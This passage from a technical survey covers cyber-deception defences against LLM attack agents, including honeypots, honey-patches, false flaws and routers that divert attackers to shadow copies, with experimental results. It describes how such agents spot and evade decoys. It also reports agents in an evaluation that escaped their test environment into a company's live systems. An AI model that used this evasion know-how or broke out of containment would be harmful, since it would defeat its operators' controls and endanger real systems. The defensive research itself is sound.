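In the equilibrium just above this limit, the attacker still tries all of the quiet hosts but only some of the busy ones, and the defender makes some honeypots look quiet. The payoffs in both this game and the one with leaky disguises are assumptions. The thresholds show the direction of each factor's effect, but a defender can't use them to calculate how many decoys to buy without knowing the attacker's costs.

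### Two honeypots in a simulated network

In *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation*, Reti, Elzer and colleagues (2023) ran scripted attackers through simulated networks of 10 or 50 ordinary hosts. Three hosts held the sensitive data. One attacker scanned the whole network before attacking, another scanned and attacked one random host at a time, and a third tried exploits on every host without scanning first, much like a computer worm. The researchers ran each combination of settings 100 times.

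For the attacker who took one host at a time, two honeypots in the ten-host network cut the success rate from 77% to 34%. The same attacker's success rate fell from 82% to 55% when the goal was only one of the three sensitive hosts, and from 41% to 5% when the goal was all three.

The simple model predicts these drops fairly well. Success depends only on whether the attacker reaches the sensitive hosts before the honeypots, so ordinary hosts can be ignored. The attacker has a 60% chance of reaching at least one of three sensitive hosts before either of two honeypots, and a 10% chance of reaching all three first. In the simulation, honeypots reduced the success rate to 67% of its original level for the easier goal and to 12% for the harder one. Even a few decoys can therefore give strong protection against an attacker who has to take over several machines.

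These figures depend on the rule that an attacker who exploited a honeypot lost at once, which amounts to a perfect alarm with an instant response. Without this rule, the same attacker would have moved on to the next host, and two honeypots would have caused only a short delay. The simulation therefore measures detection followed by immediate removal, and gives little information about deflection alone.

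### An attack agent with five dollars

In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an attack agent one to five dollars to spend on its language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, an inexpensive model from early 2025. The agent faced eight honeypots and twelve real, vulnerable machines, and had to break into as many of the real ones as it could. It was capable of breaking into four at most.

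The agent's method has three parts:

1. Before attacking, a separate program sends unusual network messages to each host and compares the replies with those of known honeypots. The agent drops the hosts that look most suspicious.
2. The agent ranks the remaining hosts with a score that rises with the severity of the host's vulnerability and the likelihood that it is real. The score falls with the risk of a honeypot and with the money already spent on that host. This spending penalty grows when the agent uses up its budget too fast.
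3. After breaking in, the agent tests whether commands behave as they would on a real machine and whether the host can send data out. If the host fails, the agent leaves.

The ranking score resembles the attack rule above, but replaces *q* with the likelihood that a host is real and *V* with the severity of its vulnerability. The screening results also match the recognition formula. The first check caught half of the honeypots and rejected no real machines, so *s* was 50% and *f* was zero. With these values, the formula predicts that honeypots fall from 40% of the candidates to 25%, the same figures that Xie and colleagues report.

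They compared the full method with an agent that chose hosts at random and one that divided its budget evenly. The table gives the average number of real machines each agent broke into over three runs.

| Budget | Full method | Even division | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $3 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| $5 | 3.66 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

With one dollar, the agents could barely break into anything, so choosing targets well made no difference. With five dollars, the full method broke into eleven machines across its three runs, compared with nine and seven for the alternatives. These numbers are small, but the full method also did better at three and four dollars.

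Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, keeping the five-dollar budget. Without the first check, the agent still broke into 3.33 machines on average, but its spending on honeypots more than tripled. Without the check after break-in, it broke into 2.66. Removing the spending penalty caused the largest drop, to 0.33, because the agent no longer moved on from hosts that were using up its money. In this test, giving up on an unproductive host mattered more than recognising a decoy. A decoy that relies on holding an attacker's attention is therefore weaker against an agent with a strict spending limit, even if the agent never recognises it.

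The check after break-in cut the average cost of entering a honeypot from 50 cents to 4 cents. That result depends on the test network, where every honeypot blocked outgoing traffic and every real machine allowed it. Many companies restrict outgoing traffic from their real servers, and the agent could mistake those servers for honeypots. Letting honeypots send some traffic would make them harder to spot but would carry the risk already seen with Cowrie.

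Checking a host for known vulnerabilities cost the agent $0.002 to $0.003, so checking 900 decoys would cost $1.80 to $2.70. Large numbers of decoys with no apparent weakness would hardly slow such an agent, because it skips hosts that seem to have nothing to exploit. A decoy has to look vulnerable to make the agent spend more.

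## False version information and unpatched decoy copies

Attackers look up version numbers in the CVE catalogue to find known flaws, and they share working exploits for many of them. Making software look old is therefore an easy way to make a machine look vulnerable.

These lookups help attackers because many owners install patches late. *The Application of Deception to Software Security Patching* (Avery, 2017) cites Verizon's 2015 data breach report, in which 99.9% of the detected exploits used flaws that had been public for at least a year. Attackers can also find a flaw by comparing the program before and after a new patch, since the changed lines show where the flaw was. In 2017, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Samba, a file-sharing program, about five days after its developers announced the fix.

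Attackers can often learn a service's version from its banner, a line of text that many services send to anyone who connects. They can also test for a flaw directly. *Engineering Cyber-Deceptive Software* (Araujo, 2016) describes how attackers send a malformed request to many servers at once. Patched servers reply with a proper error message, while unpatched ones return garbage or crash, and the attackers then send the full exploit only to the unpatched servers. A defender can therefore falsify both the version a server reports and its response to an exploit.

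### False banners and system files

*Secure (S)Hell* (Reti, Klaaßen and colleagues, 2021) presents a proxy that sits between a real Linux server and anyone who logs in over SSH. The proxy passes commands to the server and edits the replies. If an intruder asks for the name of the kernel, the core of the operating system, the proxy can return a false one, so the intruder tries exploits that can't work on the real kernel. It can also show false contents for `/proc/version`, a file where Linux reports its version. *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (Lu, Wang and Zhao, 2020) describes a related method that alters a machine's outgoing traffic to look like another operating system's.

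False version information has to be consistent. The proxy changes only what appears on the intruder's screen, so a program running on the server still reads the real version file, and an intruder who compares the two will notice the difference. Administrators also sometimes need the true version, so Reti and colleagues accept that the proxy can't hide everything. They considered lowering the version number in the SSH banner to make attackers waste time on flaws that have already been fixed, but thought this unlikely to work for SSH. Their paper presents a prototype and doesn't measure how much time attackers lose.

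Looking too old can also give a decoy away. In tests by Cordeiro and colleagues, one attack agent flagged a honeypot's web server as suspicious because its page was listed as last changed in May 1993. The agent also flagged the server's clock, which read 16 July 2026, as being set in the future. The clock was probably correct, and the language model was wrong about the current date.

Some lures for attack agents name flaws directly. *AgentSnare* (2026) lists one that uses a hidden comment on a web page to mention many famous flaws, such as Shellshock and EternalBlue. These invented or irrelevant flaws are meant to fill the agent's limited working memory with false leads.

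A false banner does not stop tools that try every exploit they have, such as a worm that attacks every address without reading the banner. If the server has a flaw the worm can use, the attack succeeds. False banners can still mislead attackers who choose exploits by version, and they require few resources. But these attackers' failed attempts are still aimed at the live server, where they may find a real flaw. An old version number may also attract attackers who would otherwise have ignored the server.

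### Honey-patches

A honey-patch blocks an exploit on the live server and lets it succeed on an unpatched decoy. Araujo, Kevin Hamlen and two colleagues introduced the method in 2014, the year of the Heartbleed flaw, which affected many web servers. An attacker could exploit Heartbleed by sending a server a short message, claiming that it was much longer, and asking the server to repeat it. The server returned the message followed by whatever was next to it in memory, which could include other people's secrets.

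The official patch for Heartbleed compares a message's claimed length with its real length and silently drops the message if the claimed length is too high. The honey-patch makes the same comparison but moves the attacker to a decoy. Araujo's team wrote it within hours of the flaw's disclosure, since they had to change only a few lines of the official patch. Every honey-patch uses the same mechanism to move attackers.

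A web server handles many visitors at once, so this machinery must move one session without disturbing the others. On the Apache web server, it works as follows:

1. The check in the patch detects a malicious request. The live server then asks a proxy, which relays all traffic between the server and its visitors, to move the session.
2. The proxy reserves a decoy from a pool of containers, which are isolated environments that share one operating system. Another program takes a snapshot of the running server process, including its memory and network connections.
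3. While taking the snapshot, the program replaces other visitors' data with invented data of the same length. For example, it swaps each visitor's internet address for a random but valid one. It leaves the attacker's own data unchanged.
4. The decoy starts up from the snapshot, and the live server ends its part in the session. The attacker's connection to the proxy stays open, and the proxy now forwards the attacker's traffic to the decoy.
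5. The decoy skips the check, so the exploit succeeds there and the attacker receives the reply that an unpatched server would give.

The decoy's file system is a copy of the live server's, with false files in place of sensitive ones. The system destroys the container and creates a fresh one when the attacker leaves, the decoy crashes, or a time limit expires. If the move to the decoy fails, for instance because resources ran out, the live server falls back on the ordinary patch and rejects the request.

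A honey-patch therefore protects the live server against the flaw it covers as well as an ordinary patch does. It also deflects the attacker, who believes the break-in has worked and has less reason to try another flaw. Honey-patches may protect unpatched machines too, because a successful probe no longer proves that a server is vulnerable. Araujo argues that this matters in large organisations, where complete patching is rare. A 2013 audit of the US Department of Energy found that 60% of its desktop computers lacked critical updates.

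### The cost and coverage of honey-patches

Araujo measured how long servers took to answer ordinary and malicious requests. The tests ran on a single computer, so the times leave out the delays of a real network.

| Request | Response time |
|---|---|
| Attack on Apache, with removal of secrets | about 0.40 s |
| Attack on Apache, without removal of secrets | about 0.15 s |
| Attack on Lighttpd or Nginx, two other web servers | 0.09 to 0.16 s |
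| Ordinary request to Apache, with 25 to 150 users and up to 20 simultaneous attacks | 0.0017 to 0.0025 s |
| Ordinary request in a stress test with three Apache servers | 0.0025 to 0.0059 s |

Ordinary visitors would hardly notice these delays, but attackers might. An attack request on Apache takes more than a hundred times as long as an ordinary one, and a typical network delay of a few hundredths of a second would not hide the difference. Araujo suggests slowing down harmless requests to match, but this would mean slower responses for ordinary visitors.

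Araujo examined 75 security patches for Apache from 2005 to 2013 and judged that 49 of them (65%) would be easy to convert into honey-patches. These patches contain a clear yes-or-no check at which the server can send the attacker elsewhere. Other patches clean up every input without deciding whether it is malicious. A honey-patch could compare the input before and after cleaning and treat any difference as an attack, but some cleaning also changes harmless input.

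A more serious limit is that a honey-patch reacts only to flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. Araujo, Ayoade and colleagues reply in *Deception-Enhanced Threat Sensing for Resilient Intrusion Detection* that attackers may install the same malicious code whichever flaw they use to get in, so a detector trained on code captured in decoys could recognise it when it arrives through an unknown flaw. This works only if attackers reuse their code, and it detects attackers without diverting them. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the need for a patch by sending all later requests from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy.

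Copying a live process is also risky because an attacker who takes full control of the decoy can read any real secret left in its memory. Araujo's first version searched for secrets in the parts of memory where Apache usually keeps visitors' data, so it could miss secrets stored elsewhere. An administrator also had to adapt the search to each server program.

Araujo later modified a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, to add code that labels secret data and tracks it through memory. Programmers still have to mark where the secrets originate. If they mark too much, the system can erase data that the program needs, and the decoy may stop working. For example, Apache receives a username and password as a single string, so labelling the whole string as secret would also erase the username.

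In *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors* (2022), Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues tested honey-patches on human attackers in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into programs to read a hidden piece of text called the flag. Each participant could study copies of three vulnerable programs before attacking the same programs on another machine. In one setup, the first program had no protection, the second had a honey-patch, and the third was behind a filter that blocked known attack code. Anyone who exploited the honey-patched program received a false flag.

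Bhambri and colleagues concluded that deception was the best defence against targeted attacks, ahead of patching or blocking. This ranking combines the players' results with a game model, so it depends on the points the model assigns to each outcome. In the initial version, the defender lost 5.9 points for a successful exploit and 3 for a honey-patch. A defender with different losses might do better with an ordinary patch.

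### Ghost patches

*Ghost Patches* (Avery and Spafford, 2017) proposed adding fake fixes to a real patch to mislead attackers who study patches to find flaws. The patch then appears to repair flaws that never existed. Attackers have to work out which fix is real, which gives users more time to install the patch.

Developers often fix input-handling flaws by adding a check on a value. Avery's tool adds similar fake checks at places where the program stores a value. Each fake check compares the value with a random number and then does arithmetic that doesn't affect the program's results. An attacker who compares the old and new versions finds many new checks instead of one.

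Avery and Spafford report that ghost patches made automated analysis take up to 14 times as long, with no significant effect on the speed of the program itself. The fuller results in Avery's dissertation are less impressive. Avery used KLEE, a tool that explores the possible paths through a program, as a stand-in for an attacker. In 30 small test programs, the fake checks increased the number of paths in eight, reduced it in eight and made no difference in the other 14.

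KLEE took longer on average, but Avery's significance test found a clear difference in only two of the six programs it covered. Those two results have opposite signs, which suggests that the fake checks slowed the analysis of one program and sped up the other. Adding more fake checks did not generally create more work. The 14-fold increase is therefore a best case. KLEE's running time is also only a rough guide to the work of a human attacker or an attack agent.

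An attacker can also tell the real fix from the fake ones by running the old and new versions side by side, because only the real fix changes how the program responds to malicious input. To prevent this, Avery proposes making the real fix respond as if the flaw were still there, as a honey-patch does. Avery mentions moving the attacker to a honeypot as one way to do this.

### Chaff bugs

Ghost patches and honey-patches both need a flaw that the defender already knows about. *Chaff Bugs* (Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt, 2018) tries to hide undiscovered flaws by surrounding them with thousands of harmless ones. An attacker who finds a bug must work out whether it is exploitable and then write an exploit, which can take a long time. If nearly all the bugs are harmless, most of that work is wasted.

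All the chaff bugs let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory, a common flaw that can let an attacker take over a program. Hu and colleagues made them harmless in two ways. Some bugs overwrite only a variable that the program never uses, and extra code copies the variable around to make it look important. Others overwrite sensitive data, but only with values that crash the program without giving the attacker control. The code that restricts these values is spread across the program, so an attacker must understand many separate pieces to see that the bug is useless.

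They then tested the crashing chaff bugs in three real programs. First, they ran a fuzzer for 24 hours. A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program many altered inputs and looks for crashes. Next, they triggered every chaff bug themselves and used a second tool to judge whether each crash looked exploitable.

| Program | Chaff bugs added | Chaff bugs the fuzzer found | Rated exploitable or probably exploitable |
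|---|---|---|---|
| nginx (web server) | 864 | 55 | 864 |
| file (identifies file types) | 1,000 | 350 | 1,000 |
| libFLAC (audio software) | 1,000 | 315 | 1,000 |

The rating tool was wrong about every bug, but it was easy to fool because such tools tend to treat doubtful bugs as exploitable so that developers don't overlook a real danger. The test involved no human attackers, so it does not show how much time a skilled one would lose.

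Hu and colleagues did not try to make the chaff bugs look natural. Each bug waits for a particular trigger value in the input, and many use the same fixed numbers, so an attacker who spots the pattern could ignore them all. Each added bug also slows the program down. Crashes are acceptable only in software that recovers from them, such as a web server that restarts a failed process without affecting other visitors.

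The method also doesn't suit open-source software. Few developers would want to work on code full of deliberate bugs, and a later change could make a harmless bug exploitable. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the source code clean and add the bugs when they build the program. The abstract of a revised version, *Towards Deceptive Defense in Software Security with Chaff Bugs* (2022), no longer calls the bugs "provably" non-exploitable.

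### False flaws for AI bug hunters

AI has made unknown flaws much cheaper to find. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, mention a case from July 2026 in which agents in an internal evaluation found and exploited an unknown flaw, escaped their test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their own defence, RedHerring, adds false flaws to source code to waste such agents' effort. (Araujo's honey-patch system has the same name but is unrelated.)

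RedHerring exploits the time agents take to check suspected flaws, since time spent on a false flaw leaves less for the real ones. In 300 recorded runs, checking a suspected flaw took an agent about 11 times as long as forming the suspicion. On average, the agents formed 32 suspicions per run, began checking 24 of them and abandoned 63% of those checks.

Each false flaw imitates a real one from the CVE catalogue, but the dangerous code runs only if the input meets a condition that no input can meet. One such condition asks for a whole number *x* whose square leaves the remainder *A* when divided by *N*:

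*x*² ≡ *A* (mod *N*)

The defender makes *N* by multiplying two secret prime numbers and chooses *A* so that no solution exists. For example, suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so *N* is 77, and *A* is 6. The square of any solution would leave remainder 6 when divided by 7, but squares can leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4. Anyone who knows the primes can quickly check that no solution exists. With very large primes, an attacker who knows only *N* and *A* has no known practical way to tell whether there is one.

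Zhang and colleagues tested RedHerring on 33 open-source projects with five language models. With the same budget, the agents found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real flaws than in the original code. They spent 31% to 51% of their output on the false flaws. An agent warned that the code might contain decoys changed its search strategy but still found 37.2% fewer real flaws than a warned agent did in the original code. The false flaws slowed the programs by less than 1%.

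This is much stronger evidence than the tests of chaff bugs and ghost patches, because it counts the real flaws that attackers found. But the real flaws are still in the code, and an attacker with a larger budget can keep searching. The decoys would also waste the time of researchers who search public code for flaws to report.

### Outdated decoys and forgotten servers

An unpatched decoy may run exactly the same software as a server that somebody forgot to update, and the same exploit works on both. But breaking into the forgotten server gives the attacker something real, so it is a plain weakness. Four conditions separate the two:

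| Condition | Outdated decoy | Forgotten server |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | An intruder can't use it to reach live systems | It may have access to other machines on the network |
| Data | Its files and passwords are false | It may hold real records and working passwords |
| Monitoring | It records what intruders do and stores the records elsewhere, so they can't alter them | Its logs may go unread |
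| Owner | A named person maintains it and eventually removes it | Nobody may know that it is still running |

Unpatched computers can lead to a breach when these conditions are not met. Araujo links missing updates on Department of Energy computers to a break-in that exposed private information about more than 100,000 people. Ownership is especially difficult for large organisations, and Araujo notes that the US Department of Defense has struggled even to keep an accurate list of its digital assets.

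A decoy that meets only some of the conditions can still be dangerous. For example, an AI company that used an older model as a decoy but left it connected to real customer data would put that data at risk.

A decoy can also become a forgotten server. If its owner leaves the company and nobody takes over, the monitoring may stop, and a later change to the network may remove the isolation. Araujo's system reduces this risk by destroying each container after use, but somebody still has to maintain the template for new ones.

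## Sending a recognised attacker to an isolated copy

Honey-patches cover only known flaws, but a router that classifies clients (the people or programs that connect) by their behaviour can also cover unknown ones. The router sits in front of the live system and monitors each client. Once a client has behaved like an attacker, the router sends all that client's later requests to a shadow copy, an isolated clone of the live system. If the client then finds a new exploit, it affects only the clone.

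The router has to recognise an attacker before the exploit arrives, and it must not mistake ordinary users for attackers.

### Shadow honeypots

Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots*, used a copy to deal with false alarms. Anomaly detectors, which flag unusual traffic, can catch new attacks, but blocking everything they flag would turn away ordinary users. The system therefore gives suspicious requests a second check:

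1. A filter drops requests that match known attacks.
2. Anomaly detectors examine the rest. One of them looks for long runs of valid machine instructions, which attackers often hide in a request to take over a program. Requests that look normal go to the ordinary version of the program.
3. Suspicious requests go to the shadow honeypot, a version of the program with extra code that catches attempts to write past the end of a block of memory. If it catches one, the system undoes the request's changes to memory and tells the filter to block similar requests. If it finds nothing wrong, the user gets the normal reply slightly later.

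The extra code slowed the Apache web server by up to 20%, but only for suspicious requests. At high sensitivity, the detectors raised 0.3 to 0.5 false alarms a minute. The shadow version of Apache could process about 1,300 requests a second, so a defender could make the detectors very sensitive without overloading it.

Despite its name, a shadow honeypot of this kind is closer to prevention than to deflection, because the attack fails there. It has to fail, since the shadow shares its memory with the live program and a successful attack would damage both. Because of this sharing, a harmless request still has its normal effect for the user even if the shadow processes it. The prototype could not undo changes outside the program's memory, such as those in a database on another machine.

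### Lures planned from source code

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, by contrast, Roh, Ryu and colleagues give the shadow copy its own network, storage and false secrets, so an attack can succeed on it without harming the live application. Their router also diverts whole clients instead of single requests.

The router recognises attackers partly by lures, which two agents plan in advance. Both run on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8. The first, the analyst, reads the application's code, configuration and database layout, with secrets removed, and sends test requests to a private copy. It then lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely, giving the address, the kind of request and the kind of attack for each. Nobody tells the analyst which flaw the application has.

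The second agent, the designer, reads only the analyst's summary. It writes fake pages, fake endpoints (addresses meant for programs rather than people), hints that lead to them, honeytokens and detection rules. Automatic checks reject any plan that would change how the real application behaves. Every fake page must also have an address that the real application doesn't use.

Planning cost about $2.00 to $2.40 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes. The router then follows the plan using fixed rules and needs no language model during an attack. The shadow copy is likely to be the largest ongoing cost, because the defender has to run every protected application twice.

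### How the router confirms an attacker

The router keeps one of three states for each client.

| State | What puts a client there | Where its requests go |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Every new client starts here | Live application |
| Suspect | A request containing a known attack pattern, or five "page not found" errors within twenty requests | Live application |
| Confirmed | Using a honeytoken, requesting a fake page or endpoint, or sending an attack pattern to a place on the analyst's list | Shadow copy |

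The designer's rules can also mark a client as a suspected or confirmed attacker. Suppose the analyst has listed a search form as a likely target for database attacks. If a client sends such an attack to the form, it is confirmed at once, and the shadow copy answers that same request. If the client sends the attack to an unlisted page instead, it only becomes a suspect, and the live application still receives the request.

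Clients never move back to an earlier state. The router also delays deceptive answers by two to four seconds, which slows the attacker down.

### CVE-Bench and ARTEX

A fair test needs applications with real flaws and attackers that can exploit them. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, collected 40 flaws in free web applications, each with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Every application runs in an isolated environment. The attack agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight goals:

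- making the site unresponsive
- reading files on the server
- creating a file on the server
- reading a secret database table
- changing the database
- logging in as the administrator
- raising an ordinary user's privileges
- making the server send a forbidden request

A grading program beside the application checks the result. The agent receives the public description of the flaw in the one-day setting but has to find the flaw itself in the zero-day setting.

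When the benchmark appeared, the best agents exploited only 13% of the flaws, even with the description and five attempts. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a 90% score for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on 34 of the 40 tasks. Auditors found problems with the original grading, but these are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

Roh and colleagues tested two attackers in the zero-day setting: Claude Opus 4.8 working as a single agent, and ARTEX, a framework that organises several agents into a team. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains that an operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal, a planning agent divides the work into tasks, and other agents carry them out with security tools.

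ARTEX's developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, but criminals and spies soon adopted it. Hale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*, reports an FBI notice about attacks on organisations in manufacturing, finance, government and other sectors since at least August. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it, including Salt Typhoon. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies still circulate.

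### Attacks that succeeded on the copy

The first experiment used Opus 4.8 as the attacker on the CVE-Bench tasks. It favours the defence, because the designer's instructions included observations of this attacker on these tasks. The second used the same tasks but replaced the attacker with ARTEX, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The third tested ARTEX on 20 flaws that had not been used in the design. In the ARTEX experiments, the grading program also ran on the shadow copy, so it could distinguish attacks diverted to the copy from attacks that failed.

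| Attacker and tasks | Live system compromised, no defence | Live system compromised, fixed plan | Exploit worked only on the copy | Planted secret reported as genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not recorded | 0 of 40 |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The zero in the second row is based on 40 runs, but only 31 were valid. Two applications failed to start, and ARTEX used a forbidden web tool in seven runs. The live application also stayed safe in those seven.

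Across both ARTEX experiments, 30 tasks had both a successful break-in without the defence and a valid run with it. ARTEX found a working exploit in 22 of the runs with the defence, and all 22 exploits hit the copy, so the defence diverted most attacks instead of stopping them. In the other eight runs it found none, perhaps because the lures used up its time or by chance.

Each task had only one run per setup, and agents' behaviour varies between runs. On three CVE-Bench tasks, for instance, ARTEX succeeded against the copy after failing against the undefended application. Chance is still unlikely to explain the fall from 30 compromises to none. However, the 95% confidence interval for the compromise rate on those 30 tasks extends up to 11.6%, so the defence could still fail sometimes.

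ARTEX also kept a shared memory across tasks, and some runs had access to notes from an earlier attack on the same flaw. The fall remained statistically significant after Roh and colleagues excluded those tasks.

An expanded version of the defence used a language model to place new lures on the copy during the attack and gave the router extra rules for confirming clients. Against this version, Opus 4.8 compromised one live application instead of five, though the difference could be chance, and ARTEX still compromised none. The language model cost about $1.80 to $1.90 per attack, and it could do little to protect the live application because it started only after the attacker was on the copy.

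Across both versions of the defence, the attacker ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and on 20 of those it had no working exploit. In one run, ARTEX identified a planted administrator password as false after the login failed, but still reported a secret key from the same file as real. An operator who trusts such a report may end the attack early, though the experiments didn't study operators' behaviour. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

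### Requests that arrive before confirmation

The live application is exposed until the router confirms the attacker. With the fixed plan, confirmation took a median of six requests and 27 seconds on CVE-Bench, and five requests and 20 seconds on the new tasks. The copy then handled more than 90% of ARTEX's requests in a typical run. In two of the 31 valid CVE-Bench runs, requests containing attack patterns reached the live application before confirmation, but none of them worked. Opus 4.8 succeeded more often, achieving one of the goals on the live application in four runs and obtaining the real secret before the router confirmed it as an attacker in a fifth.

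The analyst's list was less accurate than these results suggest, as it included the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. The list missed the flaw on six of the tasks that ARTEX had won without the defence. The router still caught ARTEX each time, because ARTEX first touched a lure or attacked another place on the list. In one of these runs, ARTEX opened a fake page only after sending more than 31,000 requests to a nonexistent address.

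Protection in those cases depended on the attacker searching widely. An attacker who already knows the flaw can skip the search and send the exploit as the first request. That request goes to the copy if the analyst has listed the right place and the router recognises the attack pattern. If the analyst missed the place, as happened in 17 of the 39 plans, the request probably reaches the live application. Neither attacker in the experiments knew the flaw in advance, so an attack of this kind wasn't tested. Patches are therefore still necessary for known flaws.

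Lures seem to catch ARTEX reliably when it has to explore. Tracebit, a company that sells planted credentials and other canaries, ran it 59 times in Amazon's cloud. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that every run touched a canary, most within five minutes. That may be early enough for an alarm, but a router that waited for a canary to be touched could miss an attacker who finds an exploit in the first minute.

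### Users sent to the copy by mistake

After each attack on a defended application, a harmless program followed the links on the site to imitate an ordinary visitor. In 117 runs, the router never confirmed the program as an attacker. It marked the program as suspect twice, both times on an application whose broken links produced a burst of errors.

This test was easy because the program didn't log in, search, upload files or use the site at the same time as an attacker, all of which real users do. Even if the 117 runs were a random sample of real visitors, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. On a site with 10,000 visitors a day, a 3% error rate would send 300 people a day to the copy.

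A legitimate customer sent to the copy by mistake might not notice. On the copy of a shop, they could place an order and receive a confirmation, while the real shop has no record of it. A blocked customer sees an error and can complain, so the company is likely to learn of the mistake sooner. Because the router never moves clients back, Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way of releasing them, but releasing a customer would not transfer the order to the live system.

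Shadow honeypots avoid this problem because they share memory with the live program, but this also means they cannot let an attack succeed. A defender therefore has to choose whether to make the copy safe for users to visit or to let attackers break it without harming the live program.

### A twin for an industrial controller

Factories and waterworks use controllers to run pumps and other machines. Many controllers communicate through Modbus, a simple protocol for reading and changing numbered memory slots called registers. One register may set a pump's speed, so changing it has a physical effect.

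Dell'Omo and Voltani (2026), in *Stinging the Swarm*, placed a gate in front of such a controller, which checks each request using a small language model and fixed rules. The gate allows reads but denies writes to nonexistent registers and to registers that could damage equipment. It allows stop commands even from untrusted clients, since blocking an emergency stop could be dangerous. If the gate classifies a client as hostile, it moves the client to a twin, a decoy controller with the same registers and simulated physical behaviour. The twin accepts every write, so the attack appears to work.

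The test of the system used 2,400 attack agents and a simulated water-pumping line. Every agent ran on a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B that no longer refuses harmful requests. Each had orders to write the largest possible value to every register it could reach. The agents were split into four groups of 600, each with different instructions about secrecy.

| Instructions on secrecy | Moved to the twin | Filled in an identifying form before the move |
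|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 100% |
| Never reveal instructions or goals | 55% | 32% |
| Expect honeypots and trust only register data | 12% | 0% |
| Pretend to be a maintenance technician | 8% | 96% |

No write changed anything on the live controller, but the twin contributed little to this result. Only about a quarter of the agents ever reached it, and the rest, which interacted only with the gate and the live controller, did no damage either. Two forms of prevention protected the live controller. The gate blocked at least 99.4% of the writes to dangerous registers in every group. It allowed 1,427 writes in total, which it judged harmless or let through as stop commands, and the controller's own check on permitted values rejected all of them.

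The attack was also crude. About 92% of the writes carried the same number, 65,535, the largest a register can hold. A more careful attacker could choose a harmful value within the permitted range, which the controller's check would not stop. Dell'Omo and Voltani report no test with legitimate operators. The controller rejected the six stop commands that the gate had let through, so the results don't show that the system would still obey a real operator in an emergency.

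The twin's main contribution was information about the attackers. Agents that reached it and kept writing received requests for information disguised as routine device forms. Among the agents ordered to reveal nothing, 38% filled one in on the twin. They gave invented names, but their forms showed which software they used and which registers they were attacking. However, agents submitted most of the forms, 1,384 of 1,621, before the gate had moved them to the twin.

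### When moving an attacker beats blocking one

Roh and colleagues did not test blocking, where the router refuses all further requests from a confirmed attacker. Blocking would have cut ARTEX off from the live application at the same request as diversion did, so the fall in compromises is evidence that the lures and detection rules worked, but it does not show that the defender needed a copy.

A blocked attacker can return under a new identity, such as another internet address. Sending the attacker to the copy instead could prevent this, because an attacker who believes the attack is going well has no reason to leave. Dell'Omo and Voltani argue against blocking large groups of agents on the grounds that attackers replace each blocked identity.

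The effect could be large. In the experiments, confirmation took about 25 seconds and ARTEX had 25 minutes for each defended application. An attacker who returned immediately after every block could make about 60 attempts in that time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding before confirmation, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

An attacker who spent the whole time on the copy would have had one attempt, with a 1% chance of success. The 1% is an assumption, and real attempts would not be independent. A defender could also reduce the advantage by blocking both the attack pattern and the address.

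Diversion loses much of this advantage against attackers who change identity routinely. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an automated system switched internet addresses without a human operator. Cisco Talos reports that attack frameworks also use residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Each new address starts in the normal state, so the attacker reaches the live application again even without having noticed the copy. The attacker may also spot the deception, for example if a file uploaded from one address is missing when viewed from another.

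Roh and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving the attacker a separate entrance to the router, and the router attributed everything that arrived there to one client. A router on the open internet would have to rely on addresses or login sessions, though it might also recognise attackers by their behaviour. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) studies how to identify the language model behind an attack and the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. If a router could recognise ARTEX, changing address would help the attacker less. But a security team using ARTEX with permission would look the same to the router.

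Diversion can also help the defender discover unknown flaws. Blocking ARTEX after six requests would usually have ended the attack before it found a working exploit. Once diverted to the copy, ARTEX found a working exploit in 26 runs, and a defender who recorded those attacks could have fixed the flaws in the live application.

However, the defender has to pay for the copy and keep it isolated and convincing. In seven of the ARTEX runs, an attacker who had broken into the copy could see internal names that distinguished it from the live system. ARTEX doesn't seem to have recognised the copy from these names, but another attacker might.

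Diversion is suited to clients that have used a planted password or opened a page with no legitimate purpose, because very few of them will be customers. A burst of errors may come from a broken link, and an unusual search may come from a customer. Blocking the client or asking for an extra login check is better in these cases, because a mistake is then visible and easy to correct.

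## Decoys that draw attackers while the real system stays reachable

In many deflection controls, the decoy sits beside the live system, and no router diverts attackers to it. An attacker can reach both, so the decoy protects the live system only while the attacker prefers the decoy.

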